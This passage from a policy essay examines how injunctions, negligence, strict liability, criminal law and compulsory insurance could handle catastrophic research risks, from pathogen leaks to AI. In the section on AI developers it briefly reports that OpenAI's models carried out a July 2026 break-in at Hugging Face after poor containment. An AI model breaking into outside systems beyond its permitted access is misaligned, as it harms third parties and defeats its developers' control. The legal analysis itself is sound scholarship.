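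The opponent could think of another mechanism the next day and start again. A workable law would need the German court's rule that a claimant must explain her mechanism coherently and answer the known objections to it. It could also bar a second review unless there was new evidence. American federal courts normally also require a claimant to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A $100 million bond would stop most claimants, whether frivolous or serious, so judges sometimes set a much smaller sum in environmental cases.

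### The bacteria that had to wait for a review

In 1983, NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with genetically engineered bacteria. The natural bacteria help ice form on leaves. Scientists had removed the gene responsible, and they hoped the altered bacteria would protect crops from frost. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued under NEPA to stop what would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. A judge halted the experiment in May 1984, and an appeals court upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

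The appeals court kept the experiment on hold until NIH had done an adequate review, because it found that the agency had failed to consider seriously whether the bacteria might spread beyond the test plot. The court did not find the bacteria dangerous, and it lifted a wider part of the order that had stopped NIH from approving other releases. The university sprayed its plants in 1987, after further reviews, with no known harm to the environment.

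The campaigners had several advantages over Wagner and Sancho. A federal agency had approved this particular experiment, so NEPA clearly applied, and the court had jurisdiction over both the agency and the university. The judges could also find the error by reading NIH's file, without predicting what the bacteria would do. The case resembles Arvidsson's proposal in that the claimants challenged the assessment and the remedy was a better assessment.

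A legal challenge is much harder to win when the agency has already assessed the risks. When campaigners challenged a high-containment laboratory for dangerous microbes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government, according to the summary in ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). The Department of Energy had taken a "hard look" at the threat of a terrorist attack on the building and considered whether an outsider or an employee might steal a pathogen and release it.

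The Supreme Court has since made this kind of case harder to win. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which concerned genetically engineered alfalfa, it held that an agency's violation of NEPA does not by itself entitle a claimant to an injunction. The claimant must still satisfy the usual test, which includes showing that irreparable harm is likely.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, goes further. The case was about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail an environmental study needs and which effects it should cover. Agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells that a railway might encourage. A flawed study does not necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency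 might have decided differently after a proper one.

The *Heckler* claimants might still win today if NIH had ignored the spread of the bacteria it was approving, because that is a direct effect of the experiment. But NIH might now be able to defeat them with a few reasoned paragraphs on the subject. Even if those paragraphs were inadequate, it could argue that it would have approved the experiment anyway. It would be even harder to use NEPA to make an agency consider misuse. If the worry were that someone elsewhere might copy an enhanced virus, the agency could compare that crime to the oil wells and decline to study it.

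NEPA also does not apply to a private experiment that needs no federal money or approval. To stop one, a claimant usually has to show that the laboratory is about to breach some other legal duty. Johnson notes that if a regulator had set binding safety standards for particle accelerators, and CERN's machine had violated one, an injunction would have been easy to justify. A licensing law could make injunctions as easy to justify for pathogen or AI research, since the judge would only have to decide whether the laboratory had the licence it needed.

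## Who is liable when research causes a disaster?

Most victims of a research disaster can sue only after a virus has escaped or an AI system has caused harm. The usual claim is negligence, which requires a victim to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. All four elements are difficult to establish after a research disaster, and no court appears ever to have ordered a laboratory to pay damages for a pandemic.

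### Duty and the EcoHealth suits

A laboratory owes a duty of care to its staff, and normally to neighbours whom a leak could injure. It is much less clear that the laboratory owes one to a stranger on another continent who catches a leaked virus two years later, because it would then owe the same duty to everyone alive.

Families of people who died of Covid-19 sued EcoHealth Alliance, the New York organisation that had passed research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Susan Heath, whose husband died in 2021, alleged that the institute had created the virus and let it escape. In *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case. The court did not decide where the virus came from, because at this stage a court assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true. Under New York law, a defendant who could have foreseen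 the harm is liable only if they also had some relationship with the victim or actual control over whoever did the damage. Heath herself stated in her complaint that EcoHealth had "no supervision nor control" over the institute.

A New York state appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, reached the same result 13 days later in *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). It held that a "general duty to society" does not support a negligence claim. It also rejected a public nuisance claim, because a private claimant must have suffered an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and people all over the world had caught the same disease. By that reasoning, a nuisance claim might succeed more easily after a leak that infected one street than after one that infected the world.

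The New York Court of Appeals refused a further appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026) in May 2026. Heath's lawyers served a petition to the US Supreme Court in December 2025, according to their *Certificate of Service* (2025), but the Court does not appear to have taken the case. EcoHealth does not appear to have paid any of these claimants. The federal government punished EcoHealth more effectively in January 2025 by barring it from federal funding for five years.

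These rulings would not necessarily protect a laboratory that did its own experiments. *Heath* does not bind later courts, and both decisions relied on EcoHealth having only provided money. A laboratory controls its own storage and waste disposal, so a claimant could more easily show that the laboratory was in the best position to prevent the harm.

### Carelessness and cause

A breach is easy to prove when staff ignore a simple rule. In the summer of 2019, a factory making brucellosis vaccine for livestock in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant. Live bacteria survived in its exhaust air and drifted over a veterinary research institute and nearby homes. By the end of 2020, more than 10,000 people had tested positive. But if a careful team does an approved experiment and the virus turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected, there may be no breach. The claimant would have to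 argue that no reasonable scientist would have done the experiment, even though a committee of scientists had approved it.

In a civil case, claimants usually have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. Victims of an outbreak can therefore recover full damages if the evidence shows a 60% chance that a laboratory caused it, but they recover nothing if the chance is 40%.

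Genetic evidence can help trace an outbreak to its source. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out in southern England in 2007, the virus was a known laboratory strain, so it had plainly come from the nearby research site at Pirbright. But two organisations on the site, the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial, worked with that strain and shared drains. Official investigators could not be certain which had released it. Scientists still disagree about whether the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory at all.

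Liability is also harder to establish when a long chain of events separates the research from the harm. Missouri sued China over the pandemic in 2020. In *The State of Missouri v. The Peoples Republic of China* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit listed what had to happen between research in Wuhan and economic losses in Missouri. An infected person had to leave China, the virus had to reach the United States and then Missouri, infections had to rise until governments told people to stay at home, and people had to obey. The court called the effects "remote and attenuated". It was applying a rule about suits against foreign states that requires a direct effect in the United States. Ordinary negligence law allows more intermediate steps, and under it someone who caught the disease would have a stronger claim than a state that lost tax revenue.

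### Which losses count

English courts have twice decided who can claim after an alleged escape from Pirbright. Cattle near the site fell ill around the start of 1960, supposedly from a virus that researchers had imported from Africa. The government closed two local markets, and a firm of auctioneers sued for its lost profits. Bannister explains in *Foot & Mouth outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent* that the judge found a duty of care only to people whose person or property the virus might foreseeably injure. That meant cattle owners, so the auctioneers lost. In a passage quoted in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, the judge observed that the auctioneers' argument would also help hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed.

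After the 2007 outbreak, 14 claimants sued the institute, Merial and the government department that had licensed them. FarmingUK reports that the seven whose animals had caught the disease settled before the hearing. The other seven had healthy animals that emergency restrictions stopped them from moving or selling. Their claims failed, according to *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by Old Square Chambers, whose barristers defended the institute.

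The judge assumed for the hearing that negligence had caused the outbreak. He also accepted that some farmers might have suffered physical damage, because animals they could not sell had grown too fat or too thin. But the virus had never reached those farms, and the government's restrictions had caused the damage. If these farmers could recover damages, he saw no principled way to exclude every haulier, slaughterhouse and auctioneer in the country.

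The judge had assumed negligence in these farmers' favour, so they cannot have lost for the reason given in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), that nobody could show negligence by a specific party. The paper is more useful on who bore the cost. Governments paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

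In a pandemic, the same rule would exclude most of the cost of lockdowns. A patient who became seriously ill could claim for her injury, but the owner of a restaurant that closed under a government order probably could not claim for lost income.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach, though the claimant must still prove causation and a loss that the law recognises. Many American courts decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute:

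1. whether the activity carries a high degree of risk;
2. whether any harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
4. whether the activity is common;
5. whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens;
6. whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

A newer version reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be common.

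The result can depend on how broadly a judge describes the activity. In *Heath*, the judges considered biomedical research in general, which is common and valuable. They noted that the complaint did not allege that EcoHealth's money had gone to gain-of-function work. An experiment to make bird flu spread through the air would be a much stronger candidate for strict liability. Few laboratories do such work, an escape could kill millions, and a large city is a questionable place for it.

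The third factor is the hardest for claimants. A laboratory will argue that good containment makes the risk very small, and a claimant who also sues for negligence supports that argument. This happened to Heath, whose accusation that EcoHealth's oversight was poor implied that proper oversight could have controlled the danger. A claimant could answer that people make mistakes even in well-run laboratories, but she would need evidence of how often they do.

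Legislators could settle the question. In a 2016 working paper quoted in Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that a statute classify such experiments as an "inherently dangerous activity". They thought courts in many common-law countries might apply strict liability even without such a statute. The EcoHealth cases concerned a funder, so they do not disprove this, but they make it risky to rely on judges. Farquhar and colleagues add that the statute should specify which losses it covers, such as damage to health but perhaps not lost tourism.

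Under the English rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land and keeps it there for an unusual purpose is liable if it escapes and does foreseeable damage. In that case, water from a new reservoir ran through disused shafts into a neighbour's coal mine and did £937 of damage, as legalguide.ie's *Dangerous Escapes* recounts. An enhanced virus seems to meet these conditions, but the rule protects land and interests in it, and the House of Lords indicated in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) that nobody can use it to claim for personal injury. A farmer whose cattle caught an engineered virus might therefore win a claim that a person who caught it would lose. The rule also didn't help the auctioneers in the 1960s or the farmers with healthy animals in 2009, because judges limited the losses just as they do in negligence.

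The case for strict liability is weaker for AI training under either country's law. Nothing physical escapes, so *Rylands* hardly applies. Under the American factors, a claimant could rely on Weil's point that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, which suggests that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Training frontier models is also uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it. But the claimant would have trouble proving that a technology with no record of catastrophes poses a high degree of risk, and the company would have plenty of evidence of the technology's value. A judge might more readily apply strict liability to something narrower, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off.

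### Who pays

An individual scientist rarely has enough money to be worth suing. The employer is normally liable for negligence that employees commit in the course of their work, so the university or company is the main target. A funder with no control over the research will usually escape liability, as EcoHealth did.

When a scientist works for the US government, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally makes the United States the defendant in her place. But the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the Act does not allow strict liability. The government also keeps its immunity for policy judgements. A decision to fund a dangerous experiment would probably count as a policy judgement, but a breach of a mandatory safety rule would not.

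The government can also give a contractor an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone else successfully sues the contractor. American military departments may give one to research contractors for risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous". This helps victims, because the government can pay more than a small company can. But it also gives the contractor less reason to be careful, unless the government checks the contractor's precautions.

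In Lanzhou, victims got money through an official scheme without having to win lawsuits. The factory belonged to a state-controlled company, which announced a first payment of 10 million yuan in September 2020. Split equally among 10,000 people, that would have been about 1,000 yuan (roughly $150) each, although more money may have followed and payments may have depended on how ill people were. The authorities also cancelled the factory's brucellosis vaccine licences and disciplined eight people. A scheme like this can pay quickly, but officials decide how much an injury is worth, and here the state also controlled the company that caused the injuries.

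Victims who sue a foreign government at home face foreign sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts usually cannot hear lawsuits against another country. Missouri sued nine defendants over COVID-19, including the Chinese government, the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit treated all nine as parts or agents of the state and rejected every claim about the virus and its spread. It allowed only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because buying and selling goods is commercial activity, which immunity does not cover.

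China did not defend the case, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24.5 billion. Dodge (2025), in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*, explains that the judge added $8.04 billion in tax revenue lost up to 2051 and about $123 million in extra spending on protective equipment, then tripled the total under competition law. None of the damages were for research, but the Missouri Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri's Historic $24 Billion Judgment*, presents the award as a judgment for "unleashing and worsening" the pandemic.

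Mississippi won a similar default judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025, as reported in Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). That case was also about protective equipment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Memorandum Opinion and Judgment* (2025).

Dodge thinks Missouri is highly unlikely to collect any money. American law protects the Chinese state's property unless China used it for the hoarding. The Wuhan institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have less protection if they do business in the United States, but Missouri notified them of the suit by email, which Dodge considers invalid. Missouri also cannot seize a private company's assets just because its owners are Chinese.

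Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to China in November 2025. The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reported in August 2026 that Hubei province had hired an American law firm to try to overturn it. In November 2026, a court in Wuhan began hearing a countersuit against Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). The city, the institute and the Academy want a public apology and reportedly about $53 billion. Experts cited by Salina Post (2025) expected the countersuit to further reduce Missouri's already remote chance of collecting. Missouri does not appear to have received any money by early December 2026.

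International organisations have their own immunity. Carrier Management (2021) reported that a judge had dismissed a claim by seven New York residents who accused the WHO of gross negligence in its response to Covid-19.

### When someone else misuses the research

Causation is hardest to establish when a criminal misuses research that someone else did in good faith. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, victims sued the company that allegedly made the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because the bombers' acts were the legal cause of the deaths.

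The main exception applies to a defendant whose duty was to guard against that crime. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people, including Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. Investigators traced the anthrax to a US Army laboratory in Maryland, and Stevens's widow sued the government and a private research institute for poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that a laboratory working with dangerous materials of this kind owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent their theft. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting fault.

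*Stevens* is probably the best American precedent for victims of stolen pathogens. The Florida judges held that creating the risk gave rise to a duty to the public, whereas the New York judges in the EcoHealth cases required a specific connection with the claimant. By analogy with *Stevens*, an AI company that guarded its model weights badly might be liable if a thief used them for an attack. The argument is harder to extend to a scientist who publishes a method for enhancing a virus, because nobody steals anything from her and the attacker still has to make the virus.

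Weil thinks a company that makes a model freely downloadable could plausibly be liable if terrorists modified it to build a biological weapon. He would not hold the company liable if its release helped competitors catch up and this led another developer to rush out something dangerous. Although the company contributed to the race, too many other people's decisions came between its release and the harm.

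### AI developers

Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, it would avoid many of the problems that defeated the Covid-19 claimants. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible, logs record much of what they did, and there is one identifiable victim. Hugging Face would still have to show that it lost money because OpenAI contained its models carelessly. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the models would do.

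Under negligence, a company that follows established safety practices is usually not liable, even if those practices are inadequate. Weil argues that only strict liability would make developers look for better methods, because they would pay for any accident that a new method could have prevented. He argues that this would not hold back useful innovation, because a company would abandon a project only if the risks exceeded the expected benefits. But a developer compares the risks with its own profits, and much of the benefit of a new model may go to other people. Weil proposes subsidising those benefits separately, but a legislature would then have to both impose strict liability and create the subsidies, each of which is difficult.

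Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. In most American states, the seller of a defective product is liable without proof of negligence. When the alleged defect is in the design, though, courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself to pursue product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability also depends on someone supplying the product, so it would not cover a model that caused damage during internal testing.

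Legislators have proposed both wider liability and new protection for developers.

| Measure | Effect on liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Rhode Island S 358 (2025) | Strict liability for certain AI injuries to people who were not using the system | Does not appear to have passed |
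| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Federal product-liability claims against AI developers | Does not appear to have passed; lapses in January 2027 |
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Protects developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they publish technical details | Does not appear to have passed; lapses in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Protects frontier developers from suits over very large disasters, on conditions | Does not appear to have passed |
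| EU AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022) | Easier access to evidence, and a presumption of causation in some cases | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Liability without fault for defective software, including AI | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The EU's proposed AI liability directive would have kept negligence as the basis of liability. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant then proved that the company had broken a relevant safety duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

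The revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help with evidence, but for a narrower group of claims. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property or data used solely for professional purposes. A company can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the uncertainty over internal use under the EU AI Act may arise here too.

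SB 3444 would have protected developers in the cases that matter most for existential risk. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would have escaped liability unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Smaller accidents would have remained subject to ordinary law, so a company could have owed more for harming 50 people than for harming 5,000. OpenAI supported the bill.

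In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but Congress does not appear to have done so. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave enforcement to the state and do not let victims sue over a violation.

Weil (2024) admits in *The limits of liability* that even strong liability would do little to influence governments, which are often immune and respond more to voters than to costs. Foreign developers with few assets in the victim's country might also ignore a judgment.

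### Criminal recklessness

The American Model Penal Code, which many states have partly adopted, defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless researcher whose virus killed someone could be guilty of manslaughter. She could be guilty of reckless endangerment even if nobody was hurt, because the Code requires only that her conduct may have put someone in danger of death or serious injury. It is uncertain whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is "substantial". The word suggests a fairly likely harm, but a jury might also consider how terrible the harm would be.

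Prosecutions over laboratory accidents are rare, and proof can be difficult even when the source seems obvious. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, died of the disease. Prosecutors charged the university under health and safety law, but a court acquitted it in 1979 because the prosecutors could not prove how the virus had reached her. Her husband received £25,000 in compensation in 1981.

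In California, prosecutors charged the chemist Patrick Harran after Sheri Sangji, a research assistant in his laboratory, died of burns from a fire in 2008. In 2014 he avoided a trial and a conviction by agreeing to do community service and pay $10,000 to a burns centre. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular scientist had started a pandemic than to link a single death to a nearby laboratory.

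A legislature can avoid this by punishing conduct that creates danger, as Canada's pathogen law does and as the proposed American ban on superintelligence would.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime of postericide, which is intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction, or near extinction, of humanity. Because the conduct only has to be fit to cause extinction, prosecutors could act before any disaster. She argues that international criminal law already exists to condemn wrongs against humanity as a whole, and that endangering humanity's survival is one of them. In a 2019 essay for UNESCO, she applied the idea mainly to people who knowingly make climate change worse, but the definition could also cover research.

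Hardly anyone intends to cause extinction, so most cases would depend on recklessness. A defendant is reckless only if she knows about the risk. CERN's physicists sincerely believed that their collider was safe, so they would not have been reckless even if they were wrong. An AI executive who has publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10% would be much easier to convict than one who never looked into the risk. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the law would also have to punish people for failing to assess the danger.

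Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct could have caused extinction. Experts disagree about whether AI and mirror life could do this, and a defence lawyer would need only one credible scientist who thought the project harmless. When many companies and governments contribute to a danger, it is hard to show that one person contributed enough to be liable.

The threat of prison may deter a reckless executive who thinks extinction very unlikely but still worries about being prosecuted. It would not deter a fanatic, and some critics doubt it would deter anyone who is undeterred by the prospect of human extinction. The greater obstacle to deterrence is jurisdiction. The natural court would be the International Criminal Court, but the United States, China and Russia are not members. Even for member states, a new crime added by amendment would generally apply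 to their citizens or territory only if they accepted the amendment. As of December 2026, no state appears to have made postericide a crime. National offences such as running an unlicensed experiment or falsifying a safety test would be much easier to prove, because the prosecutor would not have to show that the world might have ended.

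## What if the damage is too large for anyone to pay?

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million in assets and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the laboratory cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $100,000 a year. New equipment costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. This would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year but the laboratory's expected liability by only $50,000, so the laboratory does not buy the equipment.

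A stricter rule on fault would not change this decision, because the calculation already assumes the victims would win. Compulsory insurance might change it, because an insurer can pay more than the laboratory and would charge the laboratory for the risk. The table assumes that the premium equals the expected cost of claims and that the insurer lowers it as soon as the laboratory installs the equipment.

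| Money available to pay victims | Laboratory's expected cost per year | Saving from halving the risk | Does the $1 million equipment pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (no insurance) | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | No |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million | Just |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

A law that required $1 billion of cover would raise the laboratory's expected cost tenfold, but the laboratory would still not buy the equipment. The insurer must also check what precautions the laboratory takes, because if it charged the same premium regardless, the laboratory would lose even its original $50,000 incentive.

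### Putting a price on risky research

Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2017 that funders count an experiment's expected harm as part of its cost. Suppose a $2 million flu experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so the committee awarding the grant would treat the experiment as costing $3 million. It might then prefer a $2.5 million project that answers the same question with a harmless strain.

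The proposal relies on risks being easier to estimate than benefits. After the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, it commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific. The consultancy put numbers on the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. An analyst can break an accident into steps, such as a worker's infection and its spread outside the building, and estimate each one from laboratory records and epidemic models. Nobody can list an experiment's possible discoveries in advance. Under the proposal, risk specialists would set the price, and scientists would decide whether the research was worth that price.

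Compulsory insurance could put a price on the risk. A statute would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to insure against that liability. An insurer that set its premiums too low would lose money, so it would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately and resist political pressure. Laboratories could lower their premiums by working more safely, which would give engineers a reason to invent better precautions. The state would mainly need to keep the insurance market healthy.

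Alternatively, a central body could estimate the expected harm in money, using the value that officials place on a life, and charge the laboratory before it started work. This would not depend on any insurer offering cover, and the laboratory would pay for the risk without victims first having to prove whose research had caused a disaster. But the assessors would have no money at stake, so researchers or politicians might push them towards a convenient figure. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, left open who should do the assessments and whether the money should stay in one country when the risk is global.

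Insurance handles accidents better than misuse because insurers pay only when their client is liable, and a scientist would rarely be liable if a terrorist used her published method. The insurer would therefore expect few claims and charge little, however dangerous the publication was. A central charge could include the risk of misuse. This is a considerable advantage because Gryphon Scientific concluded that the security risks looked at least as large as the risk of accidents.

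Early notes from the Global Priorities Project, *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, suggest a compromise in which a laboratory would be liable if someone accidentally or deliberately released a virus made there, but not for what others did with its published findings. This limit is sensible because an insurer can inspect a laboratory's locks and staff checks but cannot predict who will read a paper.

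Both methods would make laboratories pay for a risk that the public now bears without compensation. Farquhar and colleagues would raise research budgets to offset this expense, so that money would shift to safer projects without reducing the total amount of research. They would start with the experiments covered by the 2014 pause, to limit the paperwork. They also worry that laboratories would hide accidents to avoid higher premiums, and suggest forbidding insurers to raise a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident. This would encourage honesty but stop insurers from using some of the best evidence of which laboratories are careless.

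A laboratory could also move to a country without such a charge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. This might work for university scientists, whose careers depend on publication, but not for a company that keeps its results secret. As of December 2026, no country appears to have adopted either version of the proposal for pathogen research.

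### What insurers cover now

In 2017 there was no functioning market in insurance against laboratory pandemics, for two reasons. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. The risk is also hard to model and few laboratories would need the cover, so developing a model could cost more than the business would earn. Farquhar and colleagues propose capping the liability and, if necessary, subsidising the modelling.

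Many universities instead self-insure, planning to pay claims from their own funds. This is reasonable for a laboratory fire but not for a pandemic, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that a blanket policy of self-insurance lets financial planners avoid considering the risks of particular experiments. An insurance market for such risks is probably no closer today, because many insurers have excluded communicable diseases from ordinary business policies since Covid-19.

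Much of the insurance for AI is "silent", meaning that a general policy covers AI losses only because it does not mention them. But since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far. Specialist policies cover losses such as data leaks and false output, with limits of up to $50 million. The paper predicts that companies using AI could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a market.

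Existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most cover that any one company can buy at about $20 billion. Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, at least 500 times that limit.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could probably pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, but a smaller AI company might not be able to. Requiring every developer to buy that much cover would therefore correct smaller firms' incentives the most. The same article argues that requiring the largest companies to buy cover would have other benefits. Competition and overconfidence can lead them to neglect safety, and each has little reason to fund safety research that its rivals could use. A specialised insurer covering the whole industry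 could fund that research and share the results. The article recommends compulsory cover only for catastrophic accidents, and would not let developers meet the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries.

Insurers have some record of pricing disasters that have hardly ever happened. A 1981 study of nuclear premiums estimated that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. An official report from 1975 had put it at once in 20,000. A later study of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the official report, which predates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers did much worse with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and business closures during Covid-19, which they had not foreseen. They are already aware of the possibility of laboratory leaks and uncontrolled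 AI, but AI changes much faster than reactors do, which may make its risks harder to price.

Compulsory liability cover may also raise costs for the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that making AI businesses strictly liable would duplicate insurance that potential victims already hold and raise the total cost of cover, possibly by more than the improvement in safety is worth. This objection is serious for ordinary injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because the victims' own policies also have limits and exclusions.

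### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, which insurers would not provide. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps what they owe the public after an accident. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

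Each large nuclear site must have about $500 million of insurance, which insurers provide through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Trout and colleagues put this second layer at roughly $13 billion, but under the current limits it comes to nearly $16 billion, assuming about 95 reactors and including a possible 5% surcharge. After a serious release of radiation, the owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

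Liability ends above those two layers. The Act commits Congress only to review the accident and decide how to compensate people, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering the rest. The insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet drawn on the second layer.

The arrangement encourages safety in two ways. The pool's inspectors rate each site and can add a surcharge to its premium, and their ratings broadly agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports. The second layer gives every owner a financial reason to worry about badly run reactors elsewhere.

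Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for damage above it. Suppose an accident would do $200 billion of damage beyond what the two layers could pay. If the yearly chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor, the cap is worth at most $200,000 a year to the owner, which is trivial beside a power station's revenue. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cap is worth up to $20 million a year. The true value is lower in both cases, because an owner without a cap would go bankrupt long before paying $200 billion. Much of the subsidy therefore comes from bankruptcy law and would remain if Congress repealed the cap.

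Trout and colleagues point out that the system has made the government a modest profit, but any insurer would make money if no disaster had happened yet. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm an accident can do.

Farquhar and colleagues add that reactor owners do not have to set aside money for the second layer in advance. An accident bad enough to trigger those payments might also lead officials to close other reactors, just when their owners needed the income. Catastrophe bonds would avoid this problem because investors hand over the money beforehand and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. But investors want a high return for locking up their money, and these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

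Trout and colleagues propose adapting the nuclear insurance system to AI. Developers would own a mutual insurer, private investors and other insurers would add further cover, and the government would pay for losses beyond that. In return, the government could charge premiums and require better security. Weil thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI because engineers already know how to run a reactor safely and regulators can make owners do it. AI developers still have to find safe methods, and a cap on liability would remove their reason to look for them.

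Weil has the better argument about extinction, because prompt compensation is useless if no one survives to receive it. But some useful features of Price-Anderson do not depend on the cap. A law could require AI developers to insure one another, which would give them a reason to inspect one another, while leaving each fully liable for whatever the insurance pool did not pay.

### Weil's punitive damages

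Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would also have courts award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more.

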